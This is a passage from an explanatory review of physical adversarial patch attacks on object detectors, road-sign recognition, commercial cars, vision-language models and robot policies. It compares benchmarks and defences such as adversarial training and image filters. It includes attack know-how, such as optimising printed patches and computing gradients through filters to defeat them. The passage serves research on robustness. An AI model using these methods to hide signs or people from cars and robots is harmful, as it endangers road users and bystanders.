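To match the sign's angle, software traced the sign's outline and found four reference points, such as the corners of a rectangular sign. These points determine how to stretch and tilt a flat patch so that it lies on the sign. Triangular signs have only three corners, so their correction is slightly simpler. The researchers checked the results by eye and fixed the errors.

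For the light, they used a linear formula:

relit patch = α · patch + β

Here β is the 20th percentile of the pixel values on the sign, and α is the 80th percentile minus β. If those percentiles are 0.10 and 0.45 on a sign in the shade, α is 0.35, so a black pixel in the patch becomes 0.10 and a white one becomes 0.45. The patch loses 65% of its contrast, as a real print would in the same shade.

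To check the rendering, Hingun and colleagues photographed 11 signs in four scenes, with and without a printed patch, for a total of 44 pairs. They rendered the patch onto each clean photograph and compared the result with the photograph of the real patch. The perspective correction had a typical corner error of 1.13, compared with 1.72 for a method that only moves and scales the patch. The typical error in pixel values was 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 28 on the 0–255 scale. That is more than three times the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8, so the rendering is close to a photograph but far from exact. The check compared only the images, so it doesn't establish that a detector would respond to both in the same way.

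The attacker in the main tests knows the detector and designs one patch for each class of sign. The small patch is 10 by 10 inches and covers about 9% of a stop sign 36 inches wide. The large attack uses two patches of 10 by 20 inches, which cover about 37% of the same sign. An attack succeeds if the detector found the sign before any patches were applied but then misses or mislabels it.

Hingun and colleagues also built a synthetic benchmark of the kind common in earlier work. It uses one clean drawing of each sign, which software rotates by up to 15 degrees and pastes onto a background without adjusting the lighting. They tested three detectors: Faster R-CNN, YOLOF and DINO, a transformer-based detector unrelated to the image model DINOv2. They trained a second version of each detector on patches placed at random positions, using a five-step PGD attack to optimise each patch for an individual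 sign. The table gives attack success rates for a version of the benchmark that sorts signs into 11 classes by shape and size.

| Detector | Small patch, synthetic | Small patch, realistic | Large patches, synthetic | Large patches, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, undefended | 73.1% | 39.2% | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| YOLOF, undefended | 88.6% | 38.9% | 100.0% | 86.1% |
| DINO, undefended | 56.9% | 28.0% | 96.4% | 83.5% |
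| Faster R-CNN, patch-trained | 43.9% | 5.1% | 98.8% | 53.6% |
| YOLOF, patch-trained | 73.4% | 12.7% | 98.9% | 64.3% |
| DINO, patch-trained | 22.6% | 0.1% | 52.7% | 4.3% |

The attacks succeeded less often on the realistic signs in every comparison, as Wu and colleagues and Li and colleagues would expect. Adversarial training also looked much less useful in the synthetic test than in the realistic one. With the small patch, adversarially training Faster R-CNN prevented about 40% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on synthetic signs, and 87% of those on realistic signs.

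Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches are a smaller threat than people had believed, and that adversarial training may be enough to defend against them in practice. The table supports this for small patches, but large patches still fooled the patch-trained Faster R-CNN and YOLOF on more than half of the realistic signs. The researchers reply that large patches are conspicuous, but this matters only if attackers want to avoid notice.

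### Why synthetic scores misled

Developers can't correct for the synthetic test's exaggeration with a single adjustment, because the gap between synthetic and realistic results varied too much. On synthetic signs, the patch-trained YOLOF looked no safer than the undefended Faster R-CNN, with small-patch attack success rates of 73.4% and 73.1%. On realistic signs, the rates were 12.7% and 39.2%. Hingun and colleagues also found no clear relationship between the two benchmarks when they compared attack success for each class of sign.

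Lighting had the largest effect of the factors varied. Leaving out the lighting adjustment raised the success rate by 23 percentage points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN. An unadjusted patch keeps its full range from black to white even on a sign in deep shade, which gives the attacker contrast that an ordinary print would not have. The angle correction mattered less, perhaps because a moderate tilt squashes a pattern but doesn't change its colours.

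Lighting probably explains less than half of the gap, which for small patches was 34 points on Faster R-CNN and 50 on YOLOF. Variety among the signs may explain much of the rest. A synthetic class contains a single drawing, while the realistic class of circular signs contains 7,971 signs from many countries, with different symbols. One patch has to work on all of them, including distant and partly hidden ones.

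This variety also weakens the search. Hingun and colleagues designed each patch from 50 example images, which may be too few for such a mixed class, so part of the drop in success could come from a poorer attack rather than physical limits. When they instead optimised a patch for each sign, the small patch's success rate on the trained detectors rose to 16.0% for Faster R-CNN, 28.2% for YOLOF and 2.7% for DINO. They call these rates an upper limit on what any attacker could achieve, but that holds only if their search found the best patch.

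Someone who wants to disable one particular stop sign falls between these two cases. The patch doesn't need to work on other signs, but it must work from many distances and angles as a car approaches.

### A detector that did better with patches

Oddly, the patch-trained DINO missed more signs without patches than with them. On the main version of the benchmark, which has 100 classes of sign, it missed 9.4% of signs without a patch, 1.8% with a small patch and 3.6% with the large patches.

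Hingun and colleagues suspect that the detector overfitted to adversarial patches. Its training images included many signs with patches on them, so it may have learned to treat a patch as evidence of a sign. PBCAT places its training patches at random to prevent a similar shortcut. Hingun and colleagues also used random positions, but a patch can reveal that a sign is present even if it doesn't reveal exactly where.

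One way to check would be to put patches on walls and trees and count how often the detector reports a sign. If it often does, its low miss rate is partly due to treating patches as evidence of a sign, and an attacker could use patches to make it report signs that don't exist.

Hingun and colleagues looked for hidden weaknesses by attacking DINO with patches designed for other detectors and for individual signs. None of the patches clearly defeated it, but the researchers conclude only tentatively that the trained detectors are robust.

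### What REAP leaves out

REAP uses printed patches only in the 44 pairs that check its rendering. Its attack success rates are measured on rendered patches, so they come from a better simulation, not from photographs of printed patches.

The lighting formula applies the same brightness and contrast to the whole patch, so it can represent a cloudy day or a sign in the shade, but not a streak of glare across one corner or the edge of a shadow. The patch sizes are also approximate, because the researchers assumed standard American dimensions for signs worldwide.

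Photographs of printed patches would avoid these problems. Hingun and colleagues mention one such dataset, APRICOT, which has about a thousand images. But its patches have a fixed design, size and position. They can't be redesigned to exploit a new defence, so a good score on them may only mean that an old attack doesn't transfer.

### Filmed clothing

The filmed tests of PBCAT and the spectral filter have this weakness too. Li and colleagues tested PBCAT on four videos of people wearing AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothing indoors and outdoors. The inventors of the two attacks provided the videos. The undefended Faster R-CNN often missed the wearers, while the PBCAT-trained one found them in most frames. Li and colleagues give no score and don't say which detector the clothes were designed to fool. Both attacks are older than PBCAT, so the clothes were almost certainly not designed against it.

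Zhang and colleagues tested more defences and reported scores. For each kind of clothing, they used six videos (three people in each of two scenes) and took 32 frames from each. The attacks' inventors had designed the clothes to fool undefended Faster R-CNN detectors, and Zhang and colleagues state that the test isn't adaptive. The table shows these results beside those from their adaptive attacks in simulation. Jedi, like Local Gradients Smoothing, is an older filter.

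| AP50 of Faster R-CNN | AdvTexture, simulated and adaptive | AdvTexture, filmed | AdvCaT, simulated and adaptive | AdvCaT, filmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 5.9 |
| Local Gradients Smoothing | 3.9 | 0.4 | 4.3 | 98.8 |
| Jedi | 2.3 | 80.4 | 0.7 | 92.9 |
| Spectral filter | 15.9 | 85.9 | 4.7 | 19.0 |
| Norm-bounded training | 29.1 | 99.0 | 39.6 | 100.0 |
| Spectral filter and norm-bounded training | 70.1 | 100.0 | 54.6 | 100.0 |

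Norm-bounded training alone gave almost perfect protection against the filmed clothes. This is the most direct evidence that training on faint digital noise can help against real objects, which matters because an attacker may not know which defence a camera system uses. But it is weak evidence of protection against an attacker who does know, because a defence can do very well in this test and still be easy to break. Jedi, for example, scored 92.9 against the filmed AdvCaT clothes and 0.7 against an adaptive simulation.

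Two things changed when the score rose from 29.1 to 99.0. The clothes became real, and they were no longer designed against the detector under test. The second change can raise scores even in simulation, so the rise does not prove that real attacks are weaker than simulated ones. In simulation, the spectral filter with an ordinary detector scored 58.8 against the best adaptive AdvPatch and 83.8 against a patch designed for the undefended detector. Li and colleagues found the same pattern with PBCAT, which scored 77.6 against its own adaptive AdvPatch, but 90.9 and 86.3 against two other patch attacks designed for an undefended Faster R-CNN.

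The undefended detector allows a cleaner comparison, because the clothes were designed against detectors of that kind in both settings. It scored 0.2 against AdvTexture both in simulation and on film, so printing, sewing and filming seem to have weakened the attack very little. The people and backgrounds differed between the two tests, and with results this close to zero, the attack could have lost some strength without noticeably raising the score. Still, the comparison gives no reason to expect that clothes designed to defeat a norm-trained detector would fail once they were made and filmed.

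### Tests on commercial cars

Real products are harder to attack because the attacker usually can't inspect the model. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, a 2019 paper, reports the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. Altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a car's sign recognition in real driving conditions.

Later evidence suggests that such successes don't generalise well. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. They used publicly available vision models to design printed attacks meant to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs from the cars. The attacks had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations of sign, attack, vision model and car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared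 with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

The results don't seem to be due to poor copies of the attacks. When Wang and colleagues ran their versions under the original conditions, two of the three had almost the same success rates as in the original papers, and the third did better. Some attacks also worked every time against a particular function in a car, including one whose original paper had reported a transfer success rate below 20%.

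Wang and colleagues think a major reason is that once a car has recognised a sign, it keeps the sign's type and location in memory until it has driven past. An attacker who wants to hide a sign therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car could recognise it, whereas making the car see a false sign requires succeeding only once.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. If an attack succeeds with probability p at each of n independent moments, then

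chance of hiding a real sign = pⁿ

chance of creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Over ten independent moments, an attack that hides a sign 90% of the time at each moment succeeds at all ten only 35% of the time. An attack that creates a false sign just 10% of the time at each moment succeeds at least once 65% of the time. Successive video frames resemble each other, so real moments aren't independent and the true effect is smaller. Even so, when Wang and colleagues accounted for the system's memory of signs it had detected, the success rates of some attacks fell from a reported 50% to 90% or so to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

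Partial robustness helps more against hiding attacks than scores for single images suggest, because the attack must succeed at every moment to keep the sign hidden. Suppose adversarial training lowers an attack's success rate from 99% to 80% at each moment. Over ten independent moments, the chance of hiding the sign throughout falls from 90% to 11%. The same improvement would barely help against false signs, where the attack needs to succeed only once.

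The car tests don't show whether adversarial training works on the road. The manufacturers keep their models secret, so outsiders can't tell whether they used adversarial training. The attacks were also all developed on other models, so their failure is weak evidence that a car would resist an attacker who knows its model.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

For the norm-trained Faster R-CNN and AdvTexture clothing, Zhang and colleagues report only two of the four scores needed to separate the effect of real cloth from the effect of designing the clothes against a different detector.

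| | Clothes designed against an undefended detector | Clothes designed against the norm-trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | not reported | 29.1 |
| Filmed | 99.0 | not reported |

The score for filmed clothes designed against the norm-trained detector would test the argument of Wu and colleagues and Li and colleagues directly. An experiment to measure it could go as follows:

1. Prepare three versions of one detector: undefended, norm-trained and PBCAT-trained.
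2. Design a clothing pattern against each version. Let the attacker print samples, photograph them and improve the pattern over several rounds.
3. Make each pattern into clothes in both matte and glossy fabric, along with a set in random colours.
4. Film the same people wearing every set, at the same distances and angles, in several kinds of light, both standing still and walking.
5. Render the same patterns in software under matching conditions.
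6. Run all three detectors on all the videos and all the rendered images.

The clothes in random colours would show how much unusual clothing alone confuses each detector. Swapping the clothes between detectors would show how much an attacker gains from knowing the defence, and comparing the footage with the renderings would show what the simulation misses. The glossy fabric and the walking would test coverage where it is most doubtful.

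The filmed tests in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* suggest that this is practical. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) printed patches and filmed them indoors and outdoors. However, they attacked only standard detectors, and they present the filmed results as pictures without scores.

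The experiment would need more than three people, because 32 frames of one person turning round are much less informative than 32 people. If the norm-trained detector scored about 30 against the filmed clothes designed to defeat it, the simulation would have been accurate. A score near 99 would mean that printing and filming protect the detector even from an attacker who knows the detector. A score well below 29 would mean that real clothes can fool the detector in a way the simulated attack didn't, and that developers can't rely on software tests alone.

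## Why adversarial training has rarely used physical attacks

Few detectors are available for such an experiment, because researchers have rarely trained models on physical attacks, even simulated ones. In 2019, Wu and colleagues found it odd that so much work had gone into defences against digital attacks when there was no effective defence specifically for physical ones. Rao and colleagues wrote in 2020 that defences against patches were poorly studied, and in 2025 Li and colleagues still found only "limited exploration" of adversarial training against physical attacks on detectors.

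Few methods have trained on patches, though people who introduce a new defence have a reason to understate earlier work. Li and colleagues cite only three earlier methods that do so, all for classifiers. Their count is slightly low, because Hingun and colleagues had already trained road-sign detectors on patches. Bunzel, by contrast, could take 186 norm-trained models from a single public leaderboard.

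Work from 2025 and 2026 has only partly changed this. PBCAT brought patch training to general object detectors and tested it against adversarial clothing, and several robotics groups now also train on patches. But there are still few such projects, and all of them train on simulated patches.

### A set of changes that is easy to define

A norm limit is convenient because a single number, such as 8/255, defines exactly which changes the attacker could make, and PGD can stay within the limit using a very simple projection. Undefended models also fail almost every time against such attacks, so researchers can easily see whether a defence helps.

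No formula covers all the ways someone could alter a sign or design clothing to fool a model. To describe a sticker attack, a researcher has to choose the stickers' number, size, shape and position, the colours a printer can produce, and the range of camera angles and lighting. Wu and colleagues wondered whether any single approach could cover attacks that seemed as different as glasses and stop-sign stickers.

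This explains the neglect of clothing better than the neglect of patches. Once the developer has decided where a patch goes, the training formula that Li and colleagues give is nearly the same as for norm-bounded training:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δₚ ⊙ M‖∞ ≤ β of L(θ, x + δₚ ⊙ M, y) ]

The mask M is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and β is a large limit, such as 1 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. If M is 1 everywhere and β is 8/255, the formula describes norm-bounded training. Working code for norm-bounded training could therefore be adapted to a fixed patch by adding a mask and raising β. The attack used in training doesn't have to match real attacks exactly either, since training on plain rectangles protected face networks against adversarial glasses.

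### Printing inside the training loop

Adversarial training needs new examples whenever the model changes, so making them as real objects is impractical. PBCAT's training goes through 118,287 photographs 48 times, or about 5.7 million images. If someone could print, place and photograph a patch every minute, producing that many images would take nearly eleven years, and each print would be out of date after the next parameter update.

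The attacker also needs the gradient, which measures how a small change to the pattern would affect the model's loss. Software can calculate it only by differentiating every step from the pattern to the loss, and it can't differentiate a physical printer or camera. It can differentiate the lighting formula of Hingun and colleagues, which multiplies the patch by the contrast factor α, so the gradient for the patch is α times the gradient for the relit pixels. With an α of 0.35, a small change to the pattern has 35% of the effect it would have at full contrast.

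Developers have long had such simulators. Athalye and colleagues used simulated views to optimise patterns in 2017, and for a flat sticker, pasting pixels into a photograph is enough. So although the need for a simulator explains why nobody trains on millions of real prints, it doesn't explain why so few have trained on simulated stickers.

The simulator is a more serious obstacle for clothing, because each training step would have to render a person wearing the latest pattern. Li and colleagues had a differentiable renderer that could do this, but they trained PBCAT on much simpler square patches and used the renderer to attack the finished detectors.

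### The cost of finding a position

Norm-bounded perturbations cover the whole image, so the attacker doesn't have to choose where to put them. A patch can be far more effective in some places than in others, and adversarial training works better when it finds those places.

A rectangle of 100 by 50 pixels fits into a 224-by-224 image in 125 × 175 = 21,875 positions. Testing one position takes a forward pass through the network, even if the rectangle is plain grey. Wu and colleagues tested only every fifth pixel in each direction, which leaves about 875 positions. Their faster version uses the gradient to choose 30 candidate positions.

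The next table shows the passes needed to build one training example, if the attacker then runs 50 PGD steps inside the rectangle.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| PGD at every position | 1,093,750 | 1,093,750 |
| Grey rectangle at every position, then PGD | 21,925 | 50 |
| Grey rectangle at every fifth pixel, then PGD | 925 | 50 |
| Gradient chooses 30 candidates, then PGD | 81 | 51 |
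| Norm-bounded PGD, 7 steps | 7 | 7 |

With the gradient shortcut, most of the computation goes into the 50 PGD steps rather than the search for a position. The shortcut sometimes makes the training less effective. Against universal patches covering 20% of the image, face networks trained on 100-by-50 rectangles scored 81.2% with the slower search and 57.5% with the shortcut. But networks trained on 70-by-70 squares did better with the shortcut, scoring 92.2% compared with 63.2%. A developer without the computing power for the full search could still have trained a useful model in 2019.

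Detectors make the problem harder because one image may contain many objects, each with its own patch. Li and colleagues estimate the passes needed if someone adapted the older methods to an image with n objects:

Wu and colleagues: n × (t + k)

Rao and colleagues: n × k × (1 + t)

Here t is the number of positions tried and k is the number of PGD steps. Rao and colleagues try new positions at every step, so the two numbers multiply. For ten objects, the first formula gives 800 passes with 30 candidate positions and 50 steps, and the second gives 1,250 with four directions and 25 steps. PBCAT needs one pass per update, however many objects there are.

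These estimates probably exaggerate the difficulty. A single backward pass gives the gradient for every pixel, so an attacker can update all ten patches at once instead of running PGD ten times. Hingun and colleagues avoided the position search by placing patches at random. They needed only a few PGD steps partly because they saved each patch and continued from it the next time its image came up.

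Training time is now a weak reason to avoid patch training. PBCAT took 38 to 48 hours to train a detector on eight GPUs, compared with 26 to 34 hours for norm-bounded training. Li and colleagues attribute most of the difference to code that selects the sub-patches on the CPU, and they expect a faster version to reduce it.

A less obvious obstacle is that PBCAT starts from a norm-trained backbone. Li and colleagues left out the popular YOLO detectors, which use custom backbones, because they knew of no norm-trained versions and training one was beyond the scope of their work. So even research on physical attacks is easier for the kinds of network that researchers have already studied with digital attacks.

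### Tests that are expensive and hard to compare

Hingun and colleagues say research on patches "has stalled to a certain extent" because the threat is hard to measure. Real-world tests take so long that they usually include too few objects to support statistical conclusions. Different groups also use different printers, distances, angles and lighting, so their results can't be compared. A driving simulator such as CARLA gives full control over the scene, but building varied scenes takes a lot of work and the images look less realistic.

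Researchers can test a new norm-bounded defence entirely on a computer and compare it with many published scores. Such comparisons are still difficult for physical attacks. Hingun and colleagues measure missed road signs, while Li and colleagues mainly measure how well detectors find people, so nobody can tell from their scores which training method is better.

This explains the shortage of filmed results well but only partly explains the shortage of training, because a developer can train and test on simulated patches without a printer, as Wu and colleagues and Rao and colleagues did. Still, results that are hard to compare make any line of research less attractive, and adversarial training takes more computation than most alternatives.

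### Defences without adversarial training

Much of the work on patches went into these alternatives. Many clean the image before the model receives it. Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS) dampens sharp changes in pixel values, SAC and PatchZero find the patch and remove it, and Jedi looks for areas with high entropy, where pixel values are unusually hard to predict. EPGF also processes the image before detection. FNC and APE instead filter the network's internal features, for example by limiting unusually large values. UDF surrounds the image with a trained frame, and NAPGuard and AD-YOLO learn to detect patches as objects.

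Li and colleagues tested all ten on Faster R-CNN with adaptive attacks. The table gives AP50 scores, including the clean score for the photographs used in the AdvPatch test.

| Defence | No attack | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| LGS | 95.9 | 24.1 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| SAC | 96.2 | 57.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| EPGF | 95.1 | 43.2 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| Jedi | 92.3 | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
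| PatchZero | 96.2 | 38.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| FNC | 96.8 | 53.0 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| APE | 96.2 | 47.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| UDF | 69.1 | 19.3 | 2.2 | 5.8 |
| NAPGuard | 96.1 | 47.0 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| AD-YOLO | 90.0 | 39.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Jedi did best against the patch, although the paper's text wrongly ranks SAC first. PatchZero and AD-YOLO barely improved on the undefended detector, and LGS and UDF did worse than no defence. The very low clothing scores are a little unfair to these defences because most were designed for patches. A filter that looks for a small suspicious area may have nothing to remove when the pattern covers a whole person.

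An attacker who knows about a filter can often get round it, even with a small patch. Besides LGS, Chiang and colleagues attacked Digital Watermarking, which masks areas where the gradient of the loss is unusually large. The defended ImageNet classifier kept 56% accuracy against an attacker who ignored the defence, but only 13% against one who allowed for it. The second attacker simply computed gradients as though masking left the image unchanged. The inventors of LGS had claimed it could resist this technique, but Chiang and colleagues got round LGS by computing gradients through the smoothing step.

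These defences still have advantages. A developer can add most of them to an existing detector without retraining it, which helps a company that bought its model. They can also stop an attacker who doesn't know about them, as Jedi did with most of the filmed clothes. They can work alongside adversarial training, as the spectral filter did with a norm-trained detector. A patch detector could also alert a person to a suspected attack, although Wu and colleagues point out that even perfect detection doesn't settle what the system should do next. For example, a car that detects a patch on a sign still has to decide whether to stop.

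Certified defences have a stronger argument in their favour, because no future attack can break a correct proof. Besides lowering accuracy, however, they need a lot of computation. For a square patch with sides of n pixels in an image with sides of m pixels, the number of positions that Chiang and colleagues have to check is

(m − n + 1)²

A 5-by-5 patch can go in 784 positions in a CIFAR-10 image, and a 50-by-50 patch can go in 30,625 positions in a 224-by-224 image. During training, Chiang and colleagues checked only a random sample of positions, or used a second network to predict which positions were most dangerous. The final certificate still requires checking every position. According to Li and colleagues, as of 2025 certified methods were slow to run and worked only against very small perturbations.

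Adversarial training looks better in this comparison than its limited use suggests. Defences that need little computation were a sensible first choice, but Chiang and colleagues had shown by 2020 that some of them fail easily.

### Is the threat too small to matter?

A sceptic could say that researchers have neglected physical attacks because these attacks aren't very dangerous. Hingun and colleagues found that small patches hide far fewer road signs under realistic conditions than in earlier simulations, and they argue that people would notice large ones. The attacks that Wang, Xie and colleagues tried on four commercial cars also mostly failed.

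This can't be the original reason for the neglect, because the evidence appeared years after researchers had settled on norm-bounded perturbations. It is harder to say whether it justifies the neglect now. Large patches made undefended detectors miss 50% to 73% of the signs in the main benchmark, so the argument depends on someone noticing the patch and removing it in time. Wu and colleagues expect most people to take stickers on a stop sign for ordinary vandalism. A patterned shirt is even less likely to attract attention, and no one is responsible for removing it.

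A low success rate can also matter when an attack is easy to repeat. Hingun and colleagues call it alarming that an attacker could distribute one sticker design for use on every sign of the same type. If the design worked on only 5% of signs, an attacker who put it on a thousand signs would still hide about fifty.

The sceptics' best results also come from detectors trained on patches, which is a reason to use adversarial training. The benchmark covers only flat, rigid signs, so its results don't apply to clothing.

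### Vision-language models and robot policies

Vision-language models are now small enough to replace detectors in some robots and cars. A user can ask the model for "the person" and receive a bounding box. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (October 2026), Liang, Luo and Yuan compared five such models with six detectors. They optimised a separate patch against each model, with full knowledge of that model, and placed it on the middle of a person. The optimisation included small rotations, changes in brightness and a penalty for unprintable colours, but they added every patch to the images digitally and printed none.

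To exclude failures caused only by hiding part of the body, they first covered the same area with a plain grey square and kept only the images in which the model still found the person. In those images, the patches succeeded against the vision-language models in 9.2% to 57.7% of cases and against the detectors in 18.2% to 78.3%.

The lowest success rates may make the models look more robust than they are. Liang and colleagues designed their attack to stop a model from starting a box. It succeeded in 55.2% and 57.7% of cases on the two vision-language models that begin each box with a special marker. The other three models write the coordinates as ordinary text, so the attack had no single marker to suppress, and it succeeded in 9.2% to 20.1% of cases. An attack designed to push the coordinates away from the person might succeed much more often.

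A patch's success also depends on how the request is worded. When the researchers reworded their request to find the person, the same patch fooled MiniCPM-V 4.6, the model with the 9.2% rate, 42.7% of the time. A developer training such a model against patches would therefore have to vary the requests as well as the images. The training examples would also need to include patches that move the box to the wrong place. This failure is more dangerous than a missing box because the software that receives the misplaced box can't detect the error.

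Liang and colleagues didn't test any defence. Adversarial training would take a lot of compute for models of this size. The largest has 3.1 billion parameters, over 300 times as many as the smallest detector in the comparison, so each extra pass through the network takes far more compute.

Robotics researchers have reduced this cost by training only the vision encoder, as in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*. The attack in that paper needs only the encoders' parameters and looks for a patch that makes the vision encoder's output as different as possible from its output for the clean image. The patch also disturbs how closely the image features match the words of the instruction. The defence then trains the vision encoder with two goals:

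1. For a patched image, produce nearly the same output as the original encoder gives for the clean image.
2. For a clean image, keep the output close to the original encoder's.

The training uses every intermediate version of the patch as well as the finished one, and regularly restarts the patch from random noise so that the encoder doesn't learn to resist only one pattern. The trained encoder made OpenVLA more robust both to this attack and to earlier patch attacks designed to disrupt the robot's movements. Some protection carried over from one way of designing patches to another, but both kinds of attack used patches and were tested in simulation.

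Most other recent work in this area studies attacks. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) optimises one patch for many scenes and draws a new position, tilt and rotation for it at every time step. This helps the patch work from many views, but a real sticker stays in place between frames. A more realistic attacker sees only the beginning of the robot's task and has to choose one fixed patch for the rest. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of attack in simulation and on real robots in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, and it significantly reduced how often the robots completed their tasks. They still describe the robustness of vision-language-action models as largely unexplored.

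New defences include *RECLAIM* (2026), which proposes using attention-based feedback to protect robots from patches. A useful next step for adversarial training would be to fine-tune an encoder on simulated patches, design a new patch against the complete robot model, then print that patch and put it in front of a real robot.
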